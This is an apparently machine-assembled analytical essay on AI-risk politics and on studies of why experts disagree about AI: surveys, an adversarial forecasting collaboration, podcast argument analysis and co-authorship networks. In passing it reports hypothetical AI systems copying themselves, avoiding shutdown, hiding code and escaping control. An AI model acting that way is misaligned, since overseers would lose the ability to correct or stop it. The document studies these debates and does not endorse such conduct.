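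Rising electricity bills are one example of this complaint. PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 states, including Virginia, pays power stations to be available when demand is highest, and households pay part of the cost through their bills. The price rose about ninefold in the auction for 2025–26. The grid's independent monitor attributed $9.3 billion of the total cost to data centres, including ones not yet built. The industry can answer that a large new customer also helps pay for the grid, and that data centres bring local governments a lot of tax. Whether neighbours gain or lose depends on how regulators divide the costs. According to The Jerusalem Post, Trump wrote that communities should reject data centres only if they want to be "backwards and poor".

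Bannon has set aside his differences with progressives over immigration to work with them on AI. He told an interviewer that if the country got AI wrong, "none of that other stuff is going to matter". Such alliances have helped defeat federal preemption of state AI laws, but the left and right still want different kinds of economy.

In October 2025 Senator Bernie Sanders and his staff warned in a report that AI and automation could replace nearly 100 million American jobs within ten years. They got the figure by asking ChatGPT to assess occupations, so it is a poor forecast. Sanders proposed a tax on companies that replace workers with machines, a 32-hour week with no loss of pay, and a share of profits and board seats for workers. Bannon calls himself a capitalist and objects to the industry's special relationship with the government. Many of his allies would reject a larger welfare state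 or stronger unions, and progressives would reject much of what religious conservatives want from laws on family life. Opponents of data centres also disagree about climate change, so a gas-fired power station could satisfy a conservative worried about bills and anger a progressive worried about emissions.

Party loyalty makes cooperation harder still, because each side wants its own party to get the credit. Gage writes that the left-wing groups want Democrats to be the party that stands up to the industry, and most of the candidates they targeted in 2026 were Republicans. Bannon remains a Trump supporter and hopes that opposing AI will secure his movement's place in history.

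A company can also satisfy some populists without satisfying others. A household that objects to higher bills may accept a data centre if its owner pays the full cost of its electricity, as Microsoft has promised to do. Kremer and Flaherty would still object to how much power the owner has.

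## Surveys, structured debates and transcripts: where experts disagree

People who campaign about AI are rarely typical of those who build and study it, and their public statements seldom reveal which belief would have to change for them and their opponents to agree. Researchers have tried to fill these gaps in three ways. Several teams have surveyed AI scientists. A forecasting institute had people who disagreed about existential risk debate it for eight weeks. Three business school scholars used language models to analyze hundreds of podcast interviews.

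### How worried are AI researchers?

In 2023 AI Impacts, a group that focuses on existential risk, surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. It asked some of them how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, and the median answer was 5%. It asked others how likely the same outcome was to happen because people could not control advanced AI, and the median answer was 10%. The second question covers only some of the cases in the first, so its outcome cannot be more likely. Naming a cause probably made the disaster easier to imagine.

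In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) asked researchers "What one thing most worries you about AI?" instead of asking for probabilities. Only 3% named existential risk, and another 4% named alignment and control. The most common answer was malicious use (11%), followed by misuse (10%), misinformation (9%) and jobs (7%).

O'Donovan's team presents the 3% as evidence that extinction gets too much attention. Few researchers put extinction first, but that doesn't mean few take it seriously. Someone who gives extinction a 5% chance may still worry most about misinformation, which is already happening. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) found that 77% of experts thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 43% thought people generally overstated those risks, so at least a fifth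 must have agreed with both.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, uses a die in *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk* to explain why similar questions get different answers. Suppose you know that one side has a star and that three others might have one. If someone asks how confident you are that a star will come up, you can reasonably say one in six. If they ask whether a star could come up, you might say four in six. CSET argues that uncertainty about AI comes mostly from ignorance rather than chance, so a single probability leaves out too much. It suggests using separate measures for the two answers, called "belief" and "plausibility".

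Low response rates are a further problem. In June and July 2024, O'Donovan's team emailed 99,516 people who had recently published AI papers. The reported response rate of 7.6% counts everyone who started the survey, but only about 5% of those emailed finished it. The team analysed 4,260 responses, 77% of them from people in universities and research organisations, so AI company staff had little influence on the results. Nobody knows whether worried researchers were more or less likely to reply than others.

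Views have also changed since 2024. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes monthly surveys of computer scientists, economists, technologists, members of the public and "superforecasters" (people with unusually accurate forecasting records). The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that, in the nine months before spring 2026, experts and superforecasters raised their expectations of AI's impact. That survey closed on 11 May, before the OpenAI break-ins and the autumn's mathematical proofs.

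### Does scepticism come from ignorance?

Field wanted to know why experts' estimates of the danger from AI differ so much. One hypothesis was that many experts had never encountered the arguments that AI is dangerous. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and about 10% replied. Of the 111 respondents, two-thirds were academics and about a sixth worked in industry. At most ten or so were safety researchers, and most of those came from the Cambridge fellowship that funded the survey.

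Respondents rated how well they knew several ideas, including instrumental convergence (the tendency of intelligent agents to pursue certain sub-goals, such as self-preservation, whatever their main goal is). 21% said they knew it well or fairly well, about 16% knew it a little, and 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name. Field therefore understates familiarity with the term by writing in the summary that only 21% "had heard of" it.

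The least concerned respondents were also the least familiar with such ideas. Among those familiar with scalable oversight, which means supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41% of the rest. Field found that respondents clustered into two groups, those who saw AI as a tool that its owners can control and those who saw future AI as an agent that may escape control.

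Field suggests that some scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from disagreement, but the evidence for that is weak. Knowing about instrumental convergence had a correlation of only 0.23 with rejecting the claim that the risks are overstated, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in those answers. Cause and effect could also run the other way, because people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety. The safety researchers in the sample know the vocabulary because they use it at work.

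Even a large correlation would not show that the experts unfamiliar with alignment terms were wrong. People can understand an idea without knowing its name, and 51% of respondents expected drives for self-preservation and control to emerge in sufficiently advanced AI. Building systems, rather than reading about alignment, may also give an engineer good reasons for confidence. Likewise, the most concerned respondents could be right even though they knew slightly less about ordinary machine learning.

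Field tested the idea more directly by giving each respondent one of four short passages to read. Three, including one by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, warned about powerful technology, and the fourth was a news article that did not mention existential risk. Opinions barely moved, and the effect was not statistically significant, but five minutes of reading is a poor test of whether an argument can persuade someone.

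### Eight weeks of argument

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes an adversarial collaboration from April and May 2023, in which opponents worked together to find out why they disagreed. The researchers recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 doubters who had previously put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1%. Nine of the doubters were superforecasters. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended many of the worried participants.

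The doubters began by reading essays by Holden Karnofsky and other material on existential risk. Participants then argued on an online forum and met an opponent by video every two weeks. Each had to summarise the other's view before the two looked for "cruxes", questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their forecasts for 2100. Participants and organisers proposed about 250 ideas for cruxes, made quick forecasts on 33 and studied four in depth. The median doubter spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

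The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The organisers defined such a catastrophe as either extinction or a collapse in which the population stays below one million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years.

| Question | Worried group's median | Doubters' median |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, first forecast | 25% | 0.10% |
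| The same, final forecast | 20% | 0.12% |
| AI kills over 60% of humanity within five years, before 2100 | 32% | 1% |
| AI outperforms people in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 88% | 90% |
| Severe harm from AI within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |
| Year in which AI displaces people as the main force shaping the future | 2045 | 2450 |

Six of the worried participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. Three of the six said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI more seriously after the release of GPT-4. The debate itself therefore changed even fewer minds than the table suggests. Participants could summarise their opponents' arguments well, so misunderstanding does not explain the gap.

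This is a small change even for an adversarial collaboration. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that about 34% of scholars who had taken part in one said that they or their opponent had changed their beliefs, 24% said nobody had, and 41% said it was complicated.

### Why the gap stayed open

Different expectations for the next few years explained little of the disagreement. One of the most useful questions for narrowing it was whether METR or a similar evaluator would find by 2030 that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Knowing the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5 on average.

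The organisers' figures show why a good crux achieves so little. A doubter who puts the risk at 1% and thinks a crux has a 20% chance of turning out "yes" would move to about 3.4% after a "yes" and about 0.4% after a "no". Weighted by their chances, these two forecasts average 1%. Rosenberg and colleagues would count this as an informative question, but even a "yes" leaves the doubter far below a 20% risk.

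The groups differed more about the long run. They expected AI to surpass people in most economic work this century, but disagreed about when it would be far better than people at everything and how often it would develop goals that could lead to extinction. The doubters also thought that killing everyone would remain difficult, and were more confident that society would respond in time.

These forecasts reflected different ideas about how the world works. The doubters assumed that it usually changes slowly. The worried group started from cases in which less intelligent species died out after a more intelligent one arrived, as many large mammals did after humans reached their continents. The worried group also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with many steps, while the doubters wanted demonstrations. The July 2026 break-ins were closer to such a demonstration than anything available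 in 2023, so the doubters' estimates may have risen since.

Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* disagreed about the preference for long arguments. One said that anyone who predicts a break with history needs several steps to explain why it will happen, while a doubter can simply cite the historical record. Another replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that failing to persuade people with good forecasting records is a bad sign.

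Those records don't settle the matter. The doubters had all taken part in a larger tournament in 2022, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* later checked the forecasts on 38 of its questions and found that superforecasters and subject experts had been about equally accurate. Success at predicting the next three years may also be weak evidence of skill at predicting the next 75.

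Both groups said they would learn a lot from seeing their own peers change their minds. The organisers think this is mainly because people would infer that their peers had seen important new evidence, but people may also want to agree with their peers. If everyone in a group waits for the others to change their minds first, the group's views will change slowly.

People who disagree widely about the probability of a catastrophe do not always have different agendas. One sceptic considered a 1% risk high. Another thought a 1% chance that most of humanity would die called for the same policies as a 25% chance. Such agreement may be less common elsewhere, because the project involved only 22 people, chosen partly for their ability to work with opponents.

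### Sorting arguments into premises

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, compared people who had mostly never debated one another. They used 491 episodes, from April 2018 to March 2026, of Lex Fridman's podcast, in which he interviews scientists, executives and others for two or three hours at a time. Language models summarised what each guest said about AI's risks and effects, then picked out 1,943 conclusions and the premises behind them. The models also added unstated premises that the arguments needed.

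Every premise belongs to one of five types.

| Type | What it asserts | Example from the podcast |
|---|---|---|
| Factual | Something is or was the case | Developers train AI on computers connected to the internet |
| Forecast | Something will happen | Superintelligence will emerge gradually |
| Causal | One thing produces, prevents or changes another | Automation widens gaps in wealth |
| Definitional | What a term covers | True connection means being deeply seen and understood |
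| Evaluative | Something is good or bad | Replacing human company with AI in dating is undesirable |

The models then paired each optimistic conclusion on a topic with every pessimistic one from a different speaker. They kept the pairs with incompatible conclusions and looked for the premises that clashed. A clash is a "root" if it does not depend on any other clash, and a "derivative" if it would disappear once the speakers settled a root.

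Speakers state many facts, so some clashes over facts would occur even if disagreements fell on premises at random. Koçak and colleagues therefore calculated an expected share for each type:

Expected share of type t = (1/N) × Σ (Oₜ + Pₜ) / (O + P)

For each pair, Oₜ and Pₜ are the numbers of premises of type t in the optimist's and the pessimist's arguments, and O and P are the total numbers of premises in each. The sum runs over all N disagreeing pairs. The expected share of causal clashes is the average share of causal premises in the two arguments. If causal premises produce more than that share of the roots, disagreement is concentrated on causal premises.

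### LeCun against Yampolskiy

One pair is Yann LeCun, who dismisses predictions of extinction, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who has put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 99%. LeCun argues that engineers will first build systems as smart as a cat and add safeguards as they go. He says that people can use good systems against any that go rogue, and that new technologies have always produced countermeasures.

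Yampolskiy argues that permanent control would require the most complex software ever written to stay free of bugs for a century or more, with no second chance after an existential mistake. A system that rewrites itself could also keep parts of its code elsewhere, where nobody can check them.

Their two arguments contain 23 premises, of which 12 are factual, seven causal, three forecasts and one definitional. The expected shares for this pair are therefore 52% factual, 30% causal, 13% forecast and 4% definitional. The models found seven clashes, three of them roots:

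- Will AI improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up? (forecast)
- Can good AI systems make the failures of rogue ones recoverable? (causal)
- Does the history of countermeasures apply to a danger that allows no recovery? (factual)

Each type accounts for a third of the root causes, so facts cause less disagreement than expected and forecasts cause more. The other four disagreements, such as whether better AI is automatically safer, depend on the forecast.

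The analysis makes the dispute much easier to follow, but its count of roots is debatable. In both the causal and the factual root, LeCun disputes the same premise, that there is no second chance, so one could treat them as a single dispute about recovery. LeCun's conclusion that the risks are manageable may even be compatible with Yampolskiy's that nobody can guarantee safety for ever, if a small remaining risk counts as manageable. How small it must be is partly a question of values, and neither argument contains a premise about values.

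### Existential risk, jobs and companionship

Koçak and colleagues repeated this comparison for 7,477 pairs on existential risk, 833 on jobs and 255 on AI's effects on human relationships. The table compares each type's expected and actual shares of root disagreements.

| Premise type | Existential risk: expected | Existential risk: actual | Jobs: expected | Jobs: actual | Relationships: expected | Relationships: actual |
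|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | 28.6% | 40.1% | 29.0% | 37.8% | 24.0% | 42.3% |
| Forecast | 10.7% | 25.7% | 18.9% | 47.8% | 12.1% | 10.7% |
| Factual | 38.6% | 19.0% | 33.8% | 7.5% | 34.2% | 6.9% |
| Evaluative | 16.6% | 11.1% | 15.8% | 6.7% | 25.6% | 29.6% |
| Definitional | 5.5% | 4.0% | 2.5% | 0.2% | 4.1% | 10.4% |

On existential risk, causal claims and forecasts make up about two-thirds of the roots of disagreement. Optimists tend to see AI as something engineers design and can predict, while pessimists see abilities and failures emerging that nobody planned. Field found a similar division in a questionnaire, between seeing AI as a tool and seeing it as an agent. The adversarial collaboration also traced much of the gap between its participants to their expectations about AI's goals and society's response.

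Forecasts matter most in the debate about jobs, where guests disagree about whether new work will replace old work as it has before. Some pairs also disagree about values. Sam Altman and the investor Ray Dalio both expect AI to eliminate jobs, but they disagree about whether the gains will spread and whether the labour market will correct itself. They also disagree about what society owes people who lose from a change that benefits the average person.

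Disagreements about AI companionship stem from values and definitions more often than expected, though the sample is small and the differences could be due to chance. For example, Eugenia Kuyda, who founded the chatbot company Replika, said that 80% of its conversations made users feel better immediately. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman did not dispute such results but prefers real human interaction, so better measurements would not end their disagreement. Only about a quarter of the opposing pairs on relationships truly contradict each other, compared with 82% on existential risk.

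Koçak and colleagues expect evidence to narrow disagreements about forecasts over time. The adversarial collaboration gives less reason to expect this for existential risk, since the answers to even its best questions for 2030 would close only about 5% of the gap.

### How far to trust the transcripts

Fridman chooses his guests, and they do not represent everyone who debates AI. Alignment was a topic in 324 conclusions and existential risk in 209, but bias and discrimination came up in only 50. Critics who focus on AI's present harms would probably have raised different disagreements.

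Language models did most of the analysis. Two doctoral students checked 200 of the extracted arguments, accepted 196 without reservation and found nothing invented. But they checked the arguments against summaries written by models, not the original interviews. They had also reviewed an earlier version of the extraction on the same 30 summaries. They did not check how the models classified disagreements. On existential risk, two models working separately traced a disagreement to exactly the same premises only about 60% of the time.

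The five types also include no separate category for disputes about what counts as evidence. Marc Andreessen told Fridman that arguments for existential risk cannot be tested, while Yudkowsky described specific steps by which an AI system might escape. The models classified the root of this disagreement as factual, but a new fact might not settle it, because the two men disagree about whether a detailed scenario is evidence. The adversarial collaboration found a similar split over long theoretical arguments.

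Another limit is that people in interviews may give reasons other than the ones that convinced them. Koçak and colleagues acknowledge this and make no claim about why speakers argue as they do.

### Ideology and interest

These findings do not rule out ideology or self-interest as explanations, because either can shape a forecast. An investor who would lose money under strict regulation has a reason to believe that AI will improve gradually and stay controllable. An analysis of the investor's argument would record a disagreement about the future, even if money had influenced the forecast.

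Field's results are compatible with such an influence. Respondents who wanted developers to build AGI soon rated the claim that people can always turn AI off 3.4 out of 5 on average, compared with 1.8 among those who never wanted it built. Wanting AGI may lead some people to believe it is controllable, but others may want it because they already believed that. A survey taken at one time cannot distinguish the two groups.

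On Fridman's podcast, guests from industry were less pessimistic than academics. Their jobs may have influenced their views, but optimists may also be more willing to join AI companies, and people who build these systems may know something that others don't. Commercial interest is a poor explanation for the superforecasters' low estimates. Most of them had no obvious stake in AI, yet they put the risk more than a hundred times lower than the worried group did.

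The transcripts are better evidence against the idea that optimists care less about human survival. Most of the arguments over extinction were about whether it would happen, and hardly anyone defended extinction itself. Values matter more when people decide how much economic growth to give up for a small reduction in risk, or whether to deal with extinction or discrimination first. A better way to test for self-interest would be to follow people whose interests change, for instance when they leave an AI company or sell their shares in it, and see whether their forecasts change too.

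## Co-authorship records and interviews: who works with whom and why people join

A researcher's colleagues may influence what they believe about AI as much as their salary does. Participants in the adversarial collaboration on existential risk expected to learn a lot from seeing their own peers change their minds. If people who fear a catastrophe and people who study bias seldom work together, few of them have peers in the other group. Publication records can show how often the two groups collaborate, and interviews can suggest why.

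### Sorting papers into safety and ethics

In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) used co-authorship to measure the divide between AI safety and AI ethics. They collected 102,329 papers published at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and searched them for 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms. The safety terms included "existential risk" and "reward hacking", but also everyday words such as "testing". The ethics terms included "algorithmic bias" and "misinformation". They then used a language model to discard papers that were mainly about something else, leaving 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

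They scored each paper by dividing its safety matches by all its matches, then labelled papers scoring 1 as safety, those scoring 0 as ethics, and the rest as mixed. They pooled the scores of each author's papers to label the authors in the same way. Their analysis of the author network covers only the 4,564 people with at least two papers.

| Category | Papers | All authors | Authors with at least two papers |
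|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 44.6% | 46.5% | 27.0% |
| Ethics | 45.9% | 35.1% | 22.0% |
| Mixed | 9.5% | 18.3% | 51.0% |

Most of the safety authors are probably technical researchers rather than commentators focused on catastrophe, since the study counts a paper on stopping a chatbot from producing harmful text as safety research. The study also leaves out preprints and forum posts, where much safety research first appears.

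### How much separation would chance produce?

Roytburg and Miller measured homophily, the tendency of people to associate with others like themselves, as the share of co-author links that join two people in the same category. They found a share of 83.1% and concluded that the divide between safety and ethics is "structural".

That figure means little without a baseline. If authors chose partners at random, the expected share of links within a category would be the sum of the squared sizes of the categories:

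0.27² + 0.22² + 0.51² ≈ 0.38

Without the mixed authors, safety authors make up 55% and ethics authors 45%, and the same calculation gives about 51%.

Roytburg and Miller do not explain which categories they counted, but their other figures strongly suggest that they counted only safety and ethics. They report that 73.5% of safety authors' links go to other safety authors, and 68.2% of ethics authors' links go to other ethics authors. For every link between the two fields, there must then be about 2.8 links within safety and 2.1 within ethics. That puts 4.9 out of every 5.9 links, or 83.1%, within a single field, which is exactly the published total.

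Roytburg and Miller must therefore have dropped the mixed authors or assigned each of them to a side. Dropping them would make homophily 100% under the study's own definitions. An author counts as pure safety only if every match in their papers is a safety term, and as pure ethics only if every match is an ethics term. If one of each wrote a paper together, its matches would count for both, and at least one of them would become mixed, so no link between pure authors can cross the divide. So they probably assigned mixed authors to the nearer side, in which case the baseline is again roughly 50%. They have published their code and data, so someone could confirm this.

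Even the gap between 83% and 51% exaggerates how much people prefer like-minded partners, because co-authors share some of the papers that determine their labels. Suppose every author writes three papers, tosses a coin to choose between safety and ethics for each, and shares one paper with a given colleague. If the shared paper is about safety, each author has a three in four chance of writing mostly safety papers. The chance that both get the same label is (3/4)² + (1/4)², or 62.5%, even though nobody looked for a like-minded partner. Roytburg and Miller compared their result with networks in which they shuffled the labels or rewired the links at random. Both procedures break the connection between shared papers and shared labels, so neither corrects for this. A fairer test would label the two authors in each pair using only the papers they did not write together.

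Half of the authors who published more than once had used terms from both lists, which also makes it hard to describe the field as two separate camps. But the study counts a safety researcher as mixed for mentioning misinformation in just one paper, and people who write more papers have more chances to be counted this way. In the network, people tend to write with others who use similar vocabulary, which is a much weaker finding than a split between hostile communities.

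### The bridges between the fields

Roytburg and Miller also looked for the people who connect the two fields. They traced the shortest chain of co-authors between each safety author and each ethics author, and counted how many chains ran through the best-connected people. In their summary, they attribute more than 85% of the connections to 5% of papers, but their detailed results are about authors. Five percent of authors is roughly 230 people.

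| Measure | Observed | With shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Chains between the fields that pass through the top 1% of authors | 58.0% | 52.9% |
| Chains between the fields that pass through the top 5% of authors | 88.1% | 86.4% |
| Safety–ethics pairs connected within five steps | 16.9% | 21.5% |

The top 5% carry almost as many chains when the labels are assigned at random as they do with the real labels. Their importance therefore comes mainly from how much they publish and with how many people, and we can learn little from it about safety and ethics in particular.

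Co-authorship chains between the fields are somewhat longer than chance would produce. But ethics researchers are slightly further from one another than from safety researchers. Within five steps, 15.0% of pairs of ethics authors are connected, compared with 16.9% of pairs with one author from each field. At seven steps, same-field and cross-field pairs differ by only one percentage point, which is not statistically significant.

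People can also study the same problem without writing together. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compared the titles and abstracts of 1,770 ethics papers and 1,780 safety papers. Injustice and facial recognition came up much more in the ethics papers, and catastrophic risks and technical failures in the safety papers. But researchers in both fields worried about opaque models, unreliable benchmarks, weak governance and malicious use, though they often wanted different things from the same research. For example, ethics researchers wanted explanations that a person refused a loan could act on, while safety researchers wanted to monitor what happens inside a model.

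The language of the two fields also became more alike over time, mainly because safety papers began to read more like ethics papers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh caution that AI writing tools may have contributed by making all scientific prose more uniform. One person categorised all the papers, so another reader might have categorised some differently.

### How the safety community recruits people

Shazeda Ahmed and her colleagues studied how people enter the AI safety community and how its members decide what to believe. The researchers examined web forums and career advice, forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions, according to a talk notice from Princeton CITP, the university's centre for information technology policy. Ahmed told Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that they chose the subject in 2022 because Sam Bankman-Fried, then a cryptocurrency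 billionaire, was putting large sums into the field through his FTX Future Fund.

The researchers describe a computer science student who worries about the technology she is learning to build. She joins a student group that reads Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, finds people on a forum who share her concern and decides to spend her career reducing the risks of AI. She takes a job building language models and reads the forum's research in her spare time. Nobody has to deceive her, but by the time she can judge the arguments as an expert, her friendships and her job depend on the community that introduced her to those arguments.

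Other people join without accepting the whole outlook. Ahmed said that some computer science professors used Future Fund grants to pay for a term off from teaching and gave little thought to the ideas behind the money. People wearing effective altruism merchandise told her that they disagreed with some of the ideas but "really like the community". According to *The soul of EA is in trouble*, many people who used to call themselves effective altruists now identify only as people working on AI safety. New recruits may now learn about AI safety as a profession before they learn about the philosophy that produced it.

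### How its members settle what counts as knowledge

The practices Ahmed's team studied also influence which claims people in the community accept. To join the Alignment Forum, a more selective offshoot of LessWrong, a researcher must earn the trust of existing members, for instance by posting good work on LessWrong. Transformer reports that being a professional alignment researcher is not enough. Forecasters put probabilities on events that nobody has observed, and other members can cite those numbers as reasons for urgency. Funders who offer prizes can decide what a good argument is. In September 2022 the Future Fund offered up to $1.5 million for arguments that would substantially change its own estimates of the dangers of AI.

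Funders and mentors also influence which subjects newcomers study. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, thinks the surge of interest in mechanistic interpretability is "misguided" and attributes it to the opinions of Anthropic's leaders and associated grant-makers. Language researchers complained to Transformer that trainees who ignored mainstream conferences kept reinventing existing methods. Their complaint is better evidence of harm than the fact that members know one another, because it identifies repeated work that an outside reviewer could have prevented.

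Members mostly defend their habits as faster. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, said that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which at the frontier of AI is "like three years in the rest of the world". Alex Altair, an independent researcher, prefers to recruit people he knows because he would have to vet a stranger. David Krueger reported in 2023 that researchers also gave less flattering reasons for avoiding academic venues. Some said they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, and others said they did not know how to write a machine-learning paper.

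Speed is a good reason to publish before peer review, but not for never submitting the work afterwards. Researchers who already work with everyone they want to talk to confirm Ahmed's criticism.

Critics of the community have similarly created a place to publish among sympathetic colleagues. Ahmed's paper appeared in a special issue of the journal *First Monday*, edited by Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf, who collected papers about power in AI that had struggled to find a publisher. The contributors reviewed one another's work. According to Metcalf, earlier reviewers had objected that such papers were too negative or generalised too much about people. Those reviewers may have been unfair, but safety researchers also complained for years that academics would not take them seriously. Whatever their politics, people have a strong incentive to look for sympathetic reviewers when they keep getting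 unsympathetic ones.

### Why people signed the pause letter

In spring 2023, Struckman and Kupiec asked early signatories of the Future of Life Institute's pause letter why they had signed. They reported the answers in *Why They're Worried* (2023), a paper for a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). They emailed 143 people, mostly the first hundred signatories with public addresses and others with links to MIT. Of the 37 who contributed, 21 spoke to them and the rest filled in questionnaires.

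Almost none of the signatories interviewed had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed, and several thought it was the wrong request. Most did not expect the apocalypse that parts of the letter warned about. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi signed although he "disagreed with almost every line". Another signatory, who remained anonymous, had not read the whole letter.

They signed the letter because they thought AI companies were moving too fast and wanted to draw attention to this. Peter Reiner, who studies the ethics of neuroscience, liked the idea of a pause and hoped the letter would give companies "some cover" for being cautious. Alan Winfield wanted to reach regulators, since he thought a thousand signatures would make no difference by themselves. Signatories' worries included misinformation, unhealthy attachment to chatbots, lost jobs, environmental damage and the concentration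 of power. Critics who focus on AI's present harms share many of these concerns, and some had attacked the letter for neglecting them.

Struckman and Kupiec acknowledge that their sample was small and biased. It consisted of people the institute had approached personally, who may have signed partly as a favour to a colleague. Members of the public who found the letter later may have taken its request more literally. The interviews also took place after the leading laboratories had ignored the letter, so some signatories may have remembered their hopes as more modest than they had been.

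Even so, the answers change how one should read an open letter. A signature shows that someone thought publishing the letter with their name on it would do more good than harm, but not which sentences they believed or whether they would support the demand if a government were about to grant it. Counting names would put both Vardi and Yudkowsky on the wrong side, since Vardi signed a letter he mostly disagreed with and Yudkowsky, who wanted much more than a pause, refused to sign.

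A short statement is easier to interpret than a long one. The Center for AI Safety's statement was a single sentence on extinction, so its signatories had little else to agree with, whereas the pause letter combined a diagnosis, a deadline and a list of policies. A specific request has the advantage of showing a government what to do. Organisers who want both a clear mandate and a long list of names could ask signatories to mark the demands they support.

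### Safety experts in private

For *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), Euan McLean interviewed 17 safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024. McLean asked them how a catastrophe might happen, how people might prevent it, and which research would reduce the danger most. McLean also told them to answer from their own understanding rather than defer to other people's opinions. That instruction is useful in a close community, where ten people who repeat one respected colleague's estimate can look like ten independent judgements.

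McLean also asked what mistakes the safety community had made. Some experts criticised it for being insular and relying too much on theoretical arguments. Others thought it had encouraged a race by supporting the leading AI companies, or that campaigning for a pause had been unhelpful. The community's own experts made several of the same complaints as its critics. The interviews are mainly of historical interest, because they predate the July 2026 break-ins and most of the AI systems people now argue about.

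### How people who work with AI explain it

Most people who work with AI belong to neither a safety community nor a campaign. Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) interviewed 44 such people for *Method, Mind, and Morality*. They interviewed 30 in 2021 and 27 in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, and 13 people took part both times. The interviewees included managers, data scientists, engineers and a salesperson. The researchers found them through LinkedIn attendance lists for AI events.

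The researchers also analysed 371,312 newspaper articles and 1,391,195 posts from verified Twitter accounts. A program grouped words that appeared in similar contexts, and the researchers labelled the groups with topics such as "Bias" and "Job Replacement". They then asked the interviewees about these topics, so that the interviews would cover current topics in the press and on social media as well as each person's own interests.

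They found three recurring disputes. The first was whether people should build AI from rules written by experts or let it learn from huge amounts of data. One manager complained that models trained on past correlations had failed when COVID-19 changed everyone's behaviour, and that nobody seemed to care about cause and effect any more. The second was whether AI is a tool or something more like a coworker. Field's questionnaire and the podcast transcripts had shown a similar division between tools and agents, so three quite different methods point to it. The third was whether to slow AI down or speed it up. People who discussed the ethics of AI usually stressed either its benefits or its risks, and seldom weighed one against the other.

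The interviewees were more alike in how they dealt with responsibility. Most agreed that AI was already affecting society, but when it caused harm they usually blamed the data. One said, "There's no such thing as bias in an AI." Others blamed whoever used the system, or said that so many people had contributed to it that nobody was fully accountable. A senior policy specialist described telling clients that they had to choose between competing goals, and adding, "We will not be holding either choice against you." When the researchers asked who should make such trade-offs, the interviewees consistently named someone else.

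There were exceptions. One developer told his colleagues to stop hiding behind bad data. Another interviewee persuaded a government not to automate decisions about university scholarships, although his own company would have done the work. An engineer can also reasonably think that a legislature should decide how much privacy to give up for convenience. This becomes a problem when the engineer defers to the client, the client to the regulator, and the regulator to the engineer's expertise. Liability rules like those in the SAFE AI Act would prevent some of this by naming the developer as the liable party in advance.

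These results come from volunteers interested in professional networking. Anthis and colleagues did not try to recruit a representative sample, so the study can show that the habit exists but not how common it is. One researcher coded all the interviews.

### Reading the records and the interviews together

Co-authorship records cover thousands of people and do not depend on what anyone remembers or is willing to admit, but they cannot show why two researchers have never written together. The two may dislike each other's politics, attend different conferences, depend on different funders or have no question in common. Joint funding would help with only some of these obstacles, so anyone who wants to bring the fields together would first need to ask researchers why they do not work together.

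People can give some of those reasons in interviews, but their answers leave it unclear whether the safety community changes its recruits' minds or attracts people who already agree with it. Training programmes could help settle this. MATS, for example, rejects most of its applicants, so researchers could compare those it narrowly accepts with those it narrowly rejects, ask both groups about their beliefs before and after the programme, and see whom the applicants later write with.

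Co-authorship records and interviews can also contradict each other. Émile Torres told Hendrix about spending ten years in the movement, much of that time on AI safety, before turning to ethics and social justice. Torres is now among the movement's fiercest critics. In a network like Roytburg and Miller's, someone who had published in both fields over such a career would count as a mixed author and might seem to connect the two. A professor who took a Future Fund grant to get a term off from teaching could look like a committed safety researcher.

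## Official records: policy comments, lobbying, grants and election spending

US federal agencies publish the comments they receive on proposed rules, lobbyists report what their clients spend, and election committees name their donors. Some foundations also publish their grants. These records show where groups put their time and money, which may differ from the priorities their members describe in interviews.

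### What commenters tell regulators

An American agency that wants to issue a regulation normally has to publish a draft, invite comments and consider them. Some legal scholars fear a form of regulatory capture called "information capture", in which well-funded companies submit so much technical material that officials come to depend on it and smaller groups cannot keep up.

In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of it in 40 federal dockets on AI from ten agencies. A docket is the file for one proposed rule or request for information. The researchers analysed 2,664 substantive comments, using language models to extract the sources each comment cited and checking samples by hand.

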